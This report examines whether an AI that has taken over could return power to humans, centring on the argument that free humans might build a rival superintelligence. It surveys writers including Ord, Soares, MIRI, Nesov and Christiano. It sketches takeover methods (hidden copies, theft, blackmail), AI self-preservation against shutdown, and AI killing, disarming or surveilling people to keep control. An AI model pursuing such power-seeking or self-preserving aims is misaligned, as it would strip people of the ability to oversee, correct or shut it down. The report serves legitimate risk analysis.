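# Humanity's ability to build rival AI as a barrier to returning power

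## Human survival under an AI that holds all effective power

An artificial intelligence (AI) takeover is an event in which AI systems seize effectively all power without human consent. Most writing on takeover concerns how likely it is and how to prevent it. A smaller literature considers whether people would survive afterwards, in what conditions, and whether they could ever regain influence over the course of civilisation. According to one argument, an AI lenient enough to let people live might still be unable to hand power back, because people who were free to develop technology could build a second AI and challenge the first.

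### Superintelligence and takeover

The AI in these scenarios is usually a superintelligence, a system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task, including science, strategy and building further AI. Chess programs passed the best human players in 1997, and a superintelligence would have that kind of lead in almost every field at once. In Nautilus' *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (2020), an excerpt from the book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that humans, unlike chimpanzees, can choose their future because of human mental abilities. People would be in something like the chimpanzees' position relative to a superintelligence.

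Ord also sketches how an AI system might seize power. The system hides thousands of copies of itself on insecure computers, takes over millions more machines, uses them to steal money, and then pays, blackmails or persuades people to act for it. From there it could develop new weapons, improve its own intelligence or manipulate the leaders of major powers. It would not need robots, since dictators have gained control over large parts of the world through words alone. Ord presents this as a path that people can understand, and therefore as a lower bound on what a far more intelligent planner could find.

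The standard explanation for why an AI would seek power is that power helps with almost any goal. The philosopher Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, gives the example of money, which a system with nearly any aim can use and can usually use more of. If such a system also lacks concern for people, its goals give it no reason to hold back. Bales considers the evidence for this chain of claims speculative. To work out what would follow, he mostly assumes that AI systems gain great power.

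### Why some researchers expect people to survive

An AI that held all power and placed no value at all on human life would probably end it. Nate Soares, in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), argues that an AI truly indifferent to people would destroy all sentient life that began on Earth. Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks extinction unlikely overall, agrees about that case in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). The deaths would most likely be a by-product of industrial growth on a scale that could boil the oceans.

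Greenblatt's hope rests on how little the AI would lose by keeping people alive. Protecting them during the expansion would probably delay it by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. That delay would probably lose the AI well under a billionth of what it could eventually reach in space, so a very slight preference for human survival could be enough. Training might leave the AI with some concern for people, or another powerful party, such as an alien civilisation it later meets, might reward it for having kept them alive. Greenblatt puts the chance that the AI would have at least a small motive of this kind at perhaps 85 percent.

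An AI that cares slightly about humans might still not keep them alive. An impatient AI might consider a month's delay to spare people a serious loss, and several AIs in an industrial race might each be unwilling to accept the delay. The takeover itself could also kill a great many people, especially if the AI were weak enough to fear leaving them alive. Considering these possibilities together, Greenblatt estimates an expected death toll of about half of all living people and a 25 percent chance of extinction.

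These are guesses, as Greenblatt says. A reader who replied to the notes accepted the reasoning but put the chance that the AI would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15 percent. The reader argued, plausibly, that developers who could instil real concern for humans would probably have prevented the takeover. Survival therefore depends on training that partly succeeds, leaving the AI with some regard for people but not enough to stop it from seizing control.

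The question of returning power arises only if that partial success occurs. In this scenario, a takeover has succeeded and one AI, or a coordinated group of AIs, holds effectively all power. This report calls it the dominant AI. It does not share human goals in general, but it is lenient in the sense that it gives some weight to human survival, welfare or freedom. Humans have no weapon or ally that would let them bargain from strength, so they keep only what the AI allows.

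### Domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement

If an AI held all effective power, people would have lost power in some respects but perhaps not in others. Bales distinguishes three forms of disempowerment, which depend on different facts about what the AI does.

Power over people can be harmless. A good basketball coach decides how the players train and who takes which position, with the team's consent and for its benefit. Such power becomes domination when it is illegitimate, for instance because its holder can ignore the interests of the people under it. Bales's definition of domination, like that of the political philosopher Philip Pettit, requires only the ability to control others, not its use. An AI that ran the world's armies and economy and answered to nobody would dominate people even if it never gave them an order.

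Incapacitation is losing the ability to build a good life day to day, which includes getting food and shelter, forming friendships and finding something worthwhile to do. An AI that took nearly all resources for its own projects and left people unable to support themselves would incapacitate them without controlling anyone.

Disenfranchisement means that humanity as a whole loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation, whether it would have exercised that influence through democratic consultation or through a single dictator. Bales imagines a future in which humanity keeps most of Earth's resources while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation across it. People on Earth could live well and run their own affairs, but they would have no say in almost everything else that happened.

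Bales's galactic example shows how safe and comfortable people could be without power. It also suggests that an AI that spared humanity could grant some things and withhold others. The least it could grant is survival. Greenblatt points out that an AI with a very small motive to keep people alive might do so in a shelter while it destroyed the biosphere outside. A larger grant is welfare, which means that people live well, though someone else may arrange their lives for them. In Jack Williamson's story *With Folded Hands*, Ord's example of a failed utopia, robots protect people so thoroughly that people have almost nothing left to do. Under local self-rule, people make their own laws and settle their own disputes within limits that the AI sets, as they might on Bales's Earth. Returned power would mean that humans regain influence over the course of civilisation after the takeover.

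Under local self-rule, the dominant AI would still dominate humans because it could overrule any election result, and humans would never vote on the decisions with the largest consequences. People living this way could mistake it for returned power for a long time, since elections would take place and governments would change. Bales leaves open whether "disempowerment" is the right word for people who can still create a flourishing society of their own, because the choice of word depends partly on how bad one thinks the situation is.

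### Permanent disenfranchisement as an existential catastrophe

Many researchers think it would be very bad for humanity to survive under an AI that holds all effective power, and they rank this outcome with extinction because of how the field defines "existential". Nick Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, defines an existential risk as one that threatens the early extinction of intelligent life from Earth or the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, treats the two definitions as essentially equivalent and notes that both philosophers intend the loss to be permanent. Neither definition requires anyone to die, and in *The Precipice* Ord lists an unrecoverable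 dystopia, in which civilisation still stands, alongside extinction and unrecoverable collapse.

The lenient takeover closely fits what Bostrom calls a "flawed realisation", in which humanity reaches the highest level of technology but realises only a small part of the value it could have had, and nobody can feasibly put this right afterwards. By Bostrom's figures, if Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people throughout, it will hold about 10¹⁸ years of human life, while the accessible universe could hold at least 10³⁴ years of biological human life. A humanity that kept the whole Earth and nothing beyond it would have about one part in 10¹⁶ of what was possible.

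That comparison measures only what humans lose, and the rest may not go to waste. Both definitions use "humanity" broadly, for intelligent life that began on Earth, and the AI's own civilisation might contain a great deal of value. Greaves observes that, from an impartial point of view, AI replacing humans need not be a catastrophe if the successors are intelligent and sentient, or if they create many other beings whose lives go well. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), a widely cited report by Joe Carlsmith, likewise does not assume that humans should always keep power. It focuses on disempowerment that AI systems impose on people who have lost control of them. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a critical survey of the case for AI risk, repeats Bales's warning that many kinds of disempowerment could fall well short of existential catastrophe.

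Whether permanent disenfranchisement is an existential catastrophe therefore depends on the worth of what the dominant AI does with the galaxy's resources. If the AI uses them for things of little worth, the disenfranchisement is an existential catastrophe under both Bostrom's definition and Ord's, however pleasant life on Earth remains. An AI that does not share human goals in general would plausibly, though not certainly, use them this way.

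*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines permanent disempowerment as the loss of both meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term path and any realistic means of restoring it. It adds that people could remain numerous and prosperous throughout. Anyone who claims that disempowerment would be permanent therefore has to show that humans would have little influence and explain why they could not realistically regain it.

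Greaves argues that the arrival of a global dictatorship with about a 1 percent chance of being overthrown, and otherwise likely to last until humanity dies out, should still count as an existential catastrophe, because it moves so much probability from good futures to bad ones. By the same reasoning, an AI takeover would still be an existential catastrophe if humanity had only a faint hope of recovery, but it would be a much smaller loss if there were a good chance that the AI would later give power back. How bad a takeover by a lenient AI would be therefore depends partly on whether that AI could return power.

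### Permanent disempowerment with a good quality of life

In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, Vladimir Nesov (2025) argues that if AI development continues on its current path and soon produces systems that can advance technology without human help, humanity will probably survive, live as well as a modest share of resources permits, and never regain control of the rest. This forecast depends on the AIs endorsing human welfare at least slightly.

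Nesov argues that powerful groups treat weaker ones badly because they extract something from them, as people do from factory-farmed animals and conquerors have done from conquered populations. A mature superintelligence would have no use for human labour, so it would lack this motive. Looking after people well would take only a fraction of the resources it had already set aside for them. It would still need a little goodwill, which could come from training on human writing or from attempts at alignment that only partly worked. Nesov compares this goodwill to the attitude people would probably take towards a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. Few would want it to die out if saving it took almost no resources and was completely safe.

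On this account, the worst dangers fall in the transition, after AIs gain the upper hand but before their lead is overwhelming. Later, people lack room to grow. Nesov counts about four billion galaxies within reach, and humanity would hold only a sliver of them, which would limit how long people could live and how far any of them could develop. In the comments under the post, Nesov gave rough odds of 20 percent for extinction, 2 percent for humans securing a significant share of the cosmos, and 1 percent for a future badly at odds with what people would have wanted. That leaves about 77 percent for comfortable disempowerment.

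Some readers doubted that an AI would spare humanity just because doing so would take few resources. One repeated an analogy from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, that the sunlight Earth needs would be worth as much to a superintelligence as a couple of dollars to a billionaire, and billionaires do not give that much to everyone who could use it. Nesov answered that billionaires face far more worthy requests than they could meet, whereas humanity as a whole is a single, conspicuous case. Nesov conceded that this answer helps only if the AI already cares somewhat about humanity.

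Another reader thought the forecast unstable, because people would die out if the AIs valued them a little less, and the AIs would share actual power if they valued people a little more. On that view, a sufficiently generous AI would return power to humans. Nesov's octopus case suggests that an AI might spare humans without doing so, because the rescue had to be safe as well as easy. Nesov expects a superintelligence to make sure that the people it keeps cannot harm it, perhaps by denying them direct access to the physical world. It could do that and still give them food, medicine and long life, but perhaps not real power, since free people might build a rival AI, as Bales notes in passing.

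## The argument that a free humanity could build a rival superintelligence

Bales mentions the danger of a rival AI only briefly. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, a post mostly about energy and materials, Nate Soares gives it as a separate reason for an AI to kill people. Soares thinks an indifferent AI's need for resources is enough to explain why it would destroy humanity, but the possibility of a rival would be a reason even if people had no resources worth taking.

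The argument is that a humanity that has just built one superintelligence could build another if nobody stopped it. People alone might stand no chance against the first, but the next one they built "could in principle be a problem" for it. The AI could try to make everything it builds robust against whatever humans produce next, but Soares expects that taking humans apart would be easier. In a footnote, he considers whether the AI could monitor people instead. The monitoring would have to be pervasive, and detect and stop every attempt to build a competitor while clever people tried to subvert it. Soares thinks killing everyone sounds much easier than that too, and sees no reason for the AI to leave "clever antagonists" behind it.

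In another footnote, Soares argues that an AI would stop trading with people once it could rearrange their atoms into a better trading partner, and that it would probably act sooner to keep them from creating other AIs. On this view, the AI could end human life while people were still useful to it.

Soares does not present any of this as new. He argues only that killing humans is easier than the alternatives, and does not estimate the resources that monitoring or robust infrastructure would require. The phrase "in principle" also leaves open how likely a dangerous rival would be, and some commenters doubted that humans could catch up with an AI with such a lead.

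### Other versions of the argument

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, also treats a rival superintelligence as a distinct danger. MIRI's *The Problem* describes three kinds of behaviour that could lead a superintelligence to wipe out humanity: extracting the resources people live on, competing with them for control, and building so much machinery that waste heat makes the Earth uninhabitable within months. The rival falls under competition for control, because humans are a potential threat to any superintelligence when, "if nothing else", they could build a second one with different goals. A superintelligence with an easy way to eliminate all its rivals permanently would probably take it.

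This prediction rests on the more general claim that a system persistently pursuing a goal is liable to treat anything that could interfere with that goal as a threat. But MIRI's prediction of extinction does not depend on humans being able to build a rival. MIRI allows that a superintelligence might be too powerful to regard humans as a threat at all, and expects humans to die anyway as a side effect of its construction projects.

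Yudkowsky and Soares appear to make the point only briefly in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Book Review*, a detailed summary by a reader who largely agrees with them, gives reasons why humans would not be useful workers, trading partners or pets, then adds that people are annoying to have around because they might "set off nukes or build another superintelligence". SuperSummary's commercial study guide, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also mentions these two dangers together. An AI with copies in many places could survive the limited damage of a nuclear strike, but a rival superintelligence could keep growing and hold on to whatever it took.

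Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, reach a similar conclusion from a different worry, that an AI with a strong goal of preserving itself would want to avoid being switched off. It might first end its dependence on humans and then make sure they could never disable it. In the extreme case, eliminating them "would guarantee that we can pose no further threat".

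The risk of being switched off should fade as an AI's control grows, because people would have no way to shut down an AI that runs its own power stations and factories. They could remain able to create a rival for much longer, since they would still know that superintelligence can be built and might still have the means to build it. A rival is therefore the more relevant worry for an AI that has already taken power and is considering whether to give it back.

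### Why a threat differs from a resource cost

Leaving humans alive would use only a tiny share of a superintelligence's resources. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky writes that if a superintelligence surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, leaving a gap for sunlight to reach the Earth would mean giving up about one part in 2.2 billion (4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰) of the energy it could collect. He expects a superintelligence to refuse to give up even this much. In a comment on Soares's post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano guessed that an AI would gain only between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing humanity.

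A threat is harder for an AI to tolerate than the loss of some sunlight, because a rival could take everything the AI holds. If human freedom raised the chance of that by one in a million, the expected loss would be a millionth of everything, or about 2,200 times what the AI would lose by giving up the sunlight. The expected loss would be smaller than the loss of the sunlight only if the added chance were below one in 2.2 billion. An AI could therefore be generous enough to give people a planet and still refuse to give them the means to challenge it.

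This calculation assumes that the rival takes everything. Another commenter on the post pointed out that AIs can agree to divide the universe unless their preferences are directly opposed. If the rival settled for a tenth of the dominant AI's resources, the expected loss would also fall to a tenth, which is still far more than the sunlight is worth.

The more serious challenge to the comparison is that an AI could use resources to reduce the threat. Christiano thought that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to bring its chance of being "seriously inconvenienced by humanity" well below one in a billion. If so, dealing with the threat would take about as small a share of an AI's resources as keeping people alive.

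People would have to live under whatever security measures the AI used to prevent a rival. If those measures were guards, inspections and bans on research, people would lose some of their freedom. An indifferent AI would give that loss no weight, whereas a lenient one might consider it, depending on what it cared about.

### Restating the argument for a lenient AI

Soares limits the argument to an AI with no concern for humans, and says that an AI that cared about people and enjoyed having them around would not kill them. That leaves open what else it might do to them. If the AI places some value on human life, killing everyone would destroy something it values, so the fact that killing is easier than monitoring is no longer decisive. The AI still has a reason to prevent a rival, so it has to find a way to do so that leaves people alive.

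The AI's choice depends on what its leniency covers. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that cares slightly about "free people getting what they want", alongside a vast number of other things. They doubt that even this would turn out well, because the AI's other preferences would distort it. The AI might separate people to stop them killing one another, govern them forever by the values of the 2020s, or steer their development towards its own strange tastes. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these cases as illustrations rather than predictions, but the cases show how an AI could care about humans in some way and still place little or no value on letting them run their own affairs.

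An AI that wanted people to be alive and comfortable, and nothing more, would give up nothing by keeping power from them. Even a negligible risk of a rival would be reason enough to do so. The argument becomes a real test only when the AI places some value on human freedom and would, other things being equal, prefer to give power back. For an AI of that kind, the argument has five premises:

1. Humans who were free to develop technology could build a serious rival, meaning a superintelligence able to take resources or control from the dominant AI.
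2. The rival might not share the dominant AI's goals.
3. The dominant AI could not prevent this cheaply while leaving humans free.
4. The possible loss, weighted by its probability, outweighs the value the dominant AI places on human freedom.
5. Humans could not credibly promise to refrain from building a rival.

The conclusion is that the dominant AI will not return real power, even though it would like humans to be free. All five premises are necessary, since each rules out a different way the AI could give power back.

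### What each premise rules out

Premise 1 means that people could pose a threat to the AI. The word "serious" matters, because a second superintelligence could exist without being able to take anything from the first. One commenter on Soares's post reasoned that people who had managed to build one superintelligence would very probably manage a second. Another doubted that this would be a danger, since the existing AI would be much better than humans at building the next generation. If the premise is false, a lenient AI would not have this reason to withhold power and could let people research whatever they liked.

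Premise 2 is harder to dispute. Humans would want their AI to serve human goals, which the dominant AI does not generally share, so even a rival that worked as intended would have different aims from the dominant AI. A rival that went wrong would probably have aims that differed from both the dominant AI's and its builders'. MIRI expects present training methods to produce unpredictable stand-ins for the goals developers intend. The dominant AI could prevent these differences by supplying the design itself or by inspecting each new system before anyone switched it on. People might then have very capable AIs of their own, but only of kinds the dominant AI approved.

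To refute premise 3, a safeguard must use few resources and leave humans free. Confining every scientist would fail the second condition, though it would take a superintelligence little effort. Letting people do as they pleased while fortifying every star system against attack might leave them free but use a great many resources. Soares's footnote does not establish the premise, because monitoring humans could be much harder than killing them and still take very few resources. If a safeguard meets both conditions, the AI could return power and keep one narrow precaution, such as monitoring chip factories and large computers.

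Premise 4 assumes that the AI does not value human freedom enough to accept the danger. A reader of Nesov's forecast made a similar point, suggesting that AIs would share real power if they valued people slightly more. Whether the premise is true therefore depends on the particular AI's values as well as the size of the risk, and it could be true of one lenient AI and false of another in the same position.

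Premise 5 rules out a settlement in which humans regain power by agreeing not to build superintelligence. Bengio and colleagues observe that deals between humans tend to work when neither side can be sure of winning a conflict, and after a takeover there would be no such balance. If people could still bind themselves and their descendants, the AI could return power by treaty. A promise that held only because the AI inspected every laboratory would not refute the premise, since the inspections would be what prevented people from building a rival. Those inspections would have to pass the test in premise 3 by taking few resources and leaving people free.

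The conclusion also depends on an unstated assumption that real power includes the freedom to develop advanced technology. Humans could have a binding vote on how the galaxy's resources are used but be banned from AI research. They would then influence the course of civilisation, as returned power requires, without being able to build a rival. Someone could therefore accept all five premises and still think the AI might return power in this form, though anyone who believes that people under such a ban do not really govern themselves would disagree.

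### Killing, disarming or supervising humanity

Writers who worry about a rival superintelligence disagree about how the AI would prevent one. It might kill humans, take away their means of building a superintelligence, or let them keep those means but supervise how they use them.

An AI is most likely to kill humans out of fear of a rival during the transition period, before its lead is overwhelming. Christiano thought that killing most humans might be the easiest way for a weak AI to win a conflict, since it could struggle to ensure they were harmless any other way. For a very powerful AI, he considered the advantage negligible. A lenient AI that is past the transition period has less to fear from people and, unlike an indifferent one, has something to lose by killing them.

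To stop people from building a rival, an AI could take very little from them or nearly everything. One reader of the post suggested that it could seize all the graphics processors, the chips on which developers train AI systems, and that it would very rarely need to kill people solely to prevent a rival. A more drastic suggestion was to destroy all human technology, on the grounds that eight billion people without it would not build a superintelligence any time soon. The reader who proposed this conceded that most people depend on a global supply chain to stay alive, so the majority might die anyway. Seizing the chips would be much gentler, but people who kept their factories and knowledge could make more. The AI would have to seize the new chips too or stop people from making them, and either would require some continuing supervision.

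Supervision would let people keep more of their technology, but the AI would have to watch how they used it. Another participant in the discussion argued that an AI could run several superintelligent police for every human. The same systems could run the human habitat and its infrastructure, and they would not need much energy compared with what human bodies use. This directly answers Soares's footnote, because monitoring billions of clever people looks much less difficult if the guards are cleverer and more numerous than the people they watch. Such monitoring would also be extremely intrusive, which a lenient AI that valued freedom would have to count against it.

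One critic of MIRI's document objected in 2025 that its conclusion that a superintelligence would eliminate humans if it saw them as a threat is too hasty. People develop vaccines without exterminating every organism that carries disease, and build fences without killing every large animal. A superintelligence would have even subtler methods, including containing humans, redirecting what they do, and limiting specific human capabilities.

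The analogies are weaker than they look, because animals do not study a fence to design a way through it, and humans did eradicate smallpox once they could. The central point, that a threat can justify restrictions well short of killing, is still sound. It counts strongly against the claim that fear of a rival would lead a superintelligence to exterminate humanity. It is a much weaker objection to the argument about returning power, because selective limits on human capabilities are part of what we should expect if that argument is right. An AI that blocked only the ability to build a superintelligence would spare humanity and might leave most of ordinary life alone, but it would also ensure that nobody could ever challenge its rule.

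In the discussion under the post, Soares acknowledged a similar outcome, in which humanity is "confined to the solar system, and shackled forever to a low tech level". Soares agreed that this would differ from death but thought it unlikely. The participant who had proposed the AI police replied that survivors would not necessarily face either restriction, since an AI could avoid imposing them while giving up little. People might have advanced technology and room to spread beyond the solar system, with superintelligent police wherever they went.

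## Whether humans could build a serious rival after losing power

Superintelligent police would be unnecessary if people could never build anything that threatened the dominant AI. Premise 1 is that free humans could build a serious rival, even though the dominant AI would have far more hardware, a long head start and better researchers. The rival might catch up and compete as an equal, or grow in secret until removing it would take a lot of resources. A weaker rival could still be serious if it held or could destroy enough that the dominant AI would rather give it a share than fight.

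### The objection from the AI's lead

The best objection to the premise comes from a reader who replied to *But why would the AI kill us?*. The reader argued that a superintelligence can build new superintelligences much better than humans can, so it has more reason to worry about its own successors than about human-built rivals. It has to make sure that its successors keep its values, which the reader called "self-alignment". Humans would probably not be competitive without a close alliance with an existing superintelligence. The reader concluded that human-built rivals matter only in the transition period, before the AI's dominance is complete.

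Someone replied that an AI could face both problems at once, since having to align its own successors doesn't make a human-built superintelligence harmless. The objector accepted that this was possible, but thought it would require a modified version of the "low ceiling conjecture". The usual version holds that intelligence stops or slows sharply near the human level, which would put superintelligence out of reach or very far off. The modified version places the limit somewhat higher, so machines could pass humans quickly but not get far ahead, and people who started late might still get close to the same level.

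The objector is right about an open race. If the dominant AI keeps improving faster than humans do, a human project will be further behind when it finishes than when it began. But a rival that hides or bargains needs only enough ability to take something and keep it.

Whether a lead grows or shrinks depends on how strongly progress feeds on itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, model this with algorithmic efficiency, *A*, which rises as the compute (here, the number of computing operations) required to train a model to a given level falls. Higher efficiency can affect later research directly, because existing ideas make new ones easier or harder to find. It also makes AI more capable, and more capable AI does more of the research. The total elasticity, *E*, combines these effects. It is the percentage change in the rate of improvement,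 *Ȧ*, when *A* rises by 1 percent:

*E* = d log *Ȧ* / d log *A*

When *E* is above 1, progress accelerates even if the supply of researchers and hardware stays fixed. When it equals 1, growth is exponential, and when it is below 1, growth slows.

The same equation can describe a race between a leader and a latecomer with equal resources. If *E* is above 1, being ahead makes the leader grow faster in percentage terms, so the gap widens. If *E* is below 1, the latecomer grows faster in percentage terms, and the ratio between them shrinks towards one.

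After losing power, humans would have fewer resources than the AI. In the simplest version of the model, *Ȧ* = *L*^λ × *A*^(1−β), where *A* is efficiency, *L* is research effort, λ measures how much extra effort helps, and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If β is above zero and each side's effort is constant, the ratio of their efficiencies approaches (*L*₁/*L*₂)^(λ/β). If λ and β are both one half, an AI with a million times the research effort ends up a million times as efficient. Diminishing returns would keep the AI's lead from growing forever, but humans would stay far behind unless they had comparable resources.

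Cunningham and colleagues do not think AI has reached the accelerating case. They calculate that this would require each one-unit gain on an index of AI capabilities to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent. They roughly estimate that the increase has been 9 percent since the launch of coding agents, though it has been rising. Shortages of data, experimental hardware or human judgement could also weaken the feedback later, so even a superintelligence might widen its lead for a while and then slow down.

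AI companies regularly catch up with one another. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) placed 179 models on a single scale of capability. The ten best were within about 0.2 units of each other, while the best available model was improving by about 0.55 units a year, so the leading companies were probably only months apart. Those companies buy similar chips, recruit from the same pool of researchers and learn from one another's published work. Humans living under a dominant AI could expect much less access to such chips, researchers and publications.

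### A ceiling on intelligence

AI progress will probably level off at some point. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, by the research organisation Forethought, considers three sources of progress: better software, better chip technology and greater chip production. Forethought expects each to reach effective limits eventually, and notes that diminishing returns or regulation could slow progress long before then.

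How long latecomers would need to catch up depends on how far technology can advance. If its limits are low, people might approach the AI's level within a few years of starting, but if they are very high, the AI could stay far ahead for centuries. Even then, a dominant AI planning for billions of years has to consider that humans could eventually catch up. If it reached the limits of technology in ten years and a free humanity took ten thousand, humans would still have the same technology as the AI for almost all of the future.

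*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, by Nesov, argues that a superintelligence would probably reach the limits of technology long before it finished spreading through the universe. If it then met an alien civilisation that had also reached those limits, neither would have a technological advantage, and the border between them would depend mainly on which could claim the territory. A human civilisation with enough time and freedom would also match the superintelligence's technology, but it would start out surrounded by the superintelligence's territory.

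Even with equal technology, humans would be much weaker than the AI if they had one planet and it had a galaxy. Nesov notes that a given amount of matter can do only so much computation, and that only so much matter can be collected around one star. A mind spread over several stars would have to wait years for signals to pass between its parts. These constraints limit the size of a single fast-thinking mind. A rival with a whole star system might therefore be able to build one as capable as any individual mind on the AI's side, but the AI could have billions of them.

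Cunningham and colleagues point out that algorithmic efficiency could keep accelerating even if AI capability had reached a ceiling. The leader would then need ever less hardware to train and run its systems, but those systems would not become more intelligent. A latecomer could match their intelligence by using more hardware, if it had enough.

### Attack, defence and separate territory

How much a weaker rival could take depends partly on whether attacking is easier than defending. Nobody knows which would be easier with technology close to its physical limits. One participant in the discussion of Soares's post imagined electromagnetically launched projectiles, travelling near the speed of light, that could vaporise large areas of a planet's crust. A rival with a few such weapons could threaten enough of the dominant AI's machinery to win concessions, even though it could not conquer a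 galaxy. But the dominant AI would have far more of these weapons, so the rival would be unlikely to survive if the AI found it early.

Two other participants disagreed about defence. One thought that if everybody had access to superintelligence, defenders could hold off attackers even during open conflict, because most of the fighting would happen in software. A weak group that wanted to kill everyone would need physical means, such as an engineered virus. The other saw no plausible plan yet for removing every weakness in biology and software. Both were discussing threats to people, who are easier to harm in some ways than a dominant AI would be. A virus that killed every human would not damage computers, so a rival would need to break into the AI's software or destroy its hardware.

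If defence is easier than attack, the dominant AI's existing territory is fairly safe, but so is anything a rival claims first. Small differences in timing could then have permanent effects. A rival that launched probes before the dominant AI noticed might keep whatever the probes reached, even if it could never take anything else. Christiano made the related point that developing a couple of days faster can give one AI a much larger share in a conflict with other AIs, though it barely changes how much a whole civilisation can obtain.

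Distance would make it much easier to hide and to hold territory. The nearest star is a little over four light years away. If people there began building a superintelligence, an AI based near the Sun would learn of it about four years later, and its response would take at least four more years to arrive. One participant in the discussion expected AI to go from human level to superintelligence in less than six months. At that speed, settlers with their own industry could finish a rival years before anything arrived to stop them, unless the AI already had guards there.

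The settlers' advantage shows a weakness in the objection from the AI's lead. The argument about returning power concerns people to whom the AI has given something back, but the objection assumes they have only what a takeover left them. An AI that returned a tenth of the galaxy would also give people energy, matter, distance from itself, and the hardware they could build with these resources. Humans might therefore be harmless while they had no power, but become able to build a serious rival because the AI had returned it. A smaller grant, such as self-government on an Earth monitored by the AI, would give them far less to work with.

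### The transition period and full dominance

Humans would have their best chance of building a rival before the AI's lead became overwhelming. At that stage, they might still control factories and laboratories and have capable AIs of their own, and the AI might not be able to watch everything. The danger of a rival depends on how long this transition lasts.

One participant in the same discussion used a model of AI development to estimate that AI would go from doing 20 percent of AI research to doing all of it in slightly more than three years. Over about six more months, algorithmic efficiency would rise about a hundred-million-fold, and AI would start to approach the physical limits of what minds running on ordinary supercomputers could do. The participant did not take the forecast for those six months very seriously, because the model was better suited to the period before full automation.

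A critic expected growth to follow an S-shaped curve instead. The AI would need energy, materials, cooling and capital, and would face regulation, attacks by competitors and its own alignment problem. The critic thought intelligence could not remove any of these massive obstacles within hours or days. On that view, several groups would probably have time to build powerful AIs before any one of them could dominate.

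Nesov suggests that the first AIs able to advance technology without human help might be wiser than their developers and realise that nobody knew how to align a superintelligence. They could then try to stop anyone from building one, perhaps for decades. During this pause, they would have advantages over people, such as thinking faster and copying themselves, but they could not pull far ahead without taking the risk they were trying to prevent. A reader doubted that AIs would behave this way. The pause requires them to prefer their present values to those of smarter successors, and the reader expected any AI of that kind to favour faster progress.

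If Nesov is right, the difficulty of self-alignment weakens the objection based on the AI's lead. An AI that could not trust its successors would have a reason to stop building them, and if it stopped, its lead would no longer grow. Humans willing to accept the danger could carry on and build something more intelligent than the AI that ruled them, so that AI would have a reason to fear human researchers. If self-alignment turned out to be easy, the AI could keep improving and human projects would soon fall behind.

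An AI deciding whether to return power could avoid many of these dangers by waiting. Once its successors were reliable and its industry had spread widely, a rival that started with a few laboratories would threaten it less. The risks of the transition are therefore a better reason to delay than to refuse permanently. Anyone defending a permanent refusal has to show that humans could become dangerous even after the AI had secured its lead, for instance because technology had levelled off or because the AI had given them territory far away.

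Another argument is that people's weakness would protect them. An AI that could easily defeat humans would usually gain little by doing so, since they would not endanger its position and it could become far richer through its own work. This is a reasonable argument against an unprovoked attack on people who will stay weak, but it has less force here because the danger to the AI comes from what humans could build. One participant in the discussion argued that the faster the first AI had advanced, the smaller the threat from a later one would be, especially if the first had already seized the chips, though people might be able to make more.

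### Enhanced humans and uploaded minds

Humans might also become more intelligent themselves. A participant in the discussion mentioned intelligence augmentation and whole brain emulation as ways people might keep up with AIs well enough to trade with them. Whole brain emulation would copy a person's brain in enough detail to run it as software, often called an upload. Either technology could produce better designers of a rival AI, and a sufficiently enhanced upload might become the rival.

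Biological enhancement would probably be slow. If it worked by changing people before birth, the first generation would take about twenty years to grow up, while an AI might improve greatly in months. Even modest changes could have large effects, though. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, which mainly concerns machine learning, observes that the human brain is largely a scaled-up primate brain, yet people can do many calculations that no other primate can. Enhanced researchers might therefore find methods that ordinary researchers would miss, but the dominant AI they were competing with could use the same methods.

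Uploads could multiply much faster. One participant in the discussion pointed out that a human brain runs on about 20 watts. If a computer could run a mind as able as the mathematician John von Neumann's on the same power, a million such minds would need 20 megawatts, which the participant estimated would cost about $1,000 an hour. Nobody can yet build such a computer or copy a brain onto one, so the figure is an estimate of what physics appears to allow.

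Uploads would have several of the advantages that Nesov attributes to AIs, including higher speed and easy copying, without anyone having to design a new kind of mind. They would also start with human values. People might trust uploads of people they knew, whereas they would have to worry that an ordinary superintelligence might turn against them. The dominant AI could not trust uploads in the same way, because a large society of them could want humanity's share of the galaxy back. But the AI would probably have known how to make uploads long before humans did, and it could run minds that made better use of the same hardware.

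### Competing AIs as backers of humans

The objection based on the AI's lead does not cover humans who are closely allied with another existing superintelligence. Their ally would build the rival, so human researchers would not have to match the dominant AI. Humans might offer their ally hardware, territory or a hidden place to work, especially after receiving real power.

Such an ally could exist only if AIs had competing goals. One commenter on Soares's post thought several competing AI groups might well exist after a fast takeoff, but put the probability at no more than 80 percent. Even then, the commenter expected them to cooperate in disempowering humans, as colonial powers conquered other peoples while constantly fighting one another. Another commenter thought that if the AIs agreed to divide the universe, they might leave humanity out of the negotiations. A third doubted that AIs would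 find it easier to coordinate with one another than with humans, because game-theoretic problems make coordination difficult for everyone.

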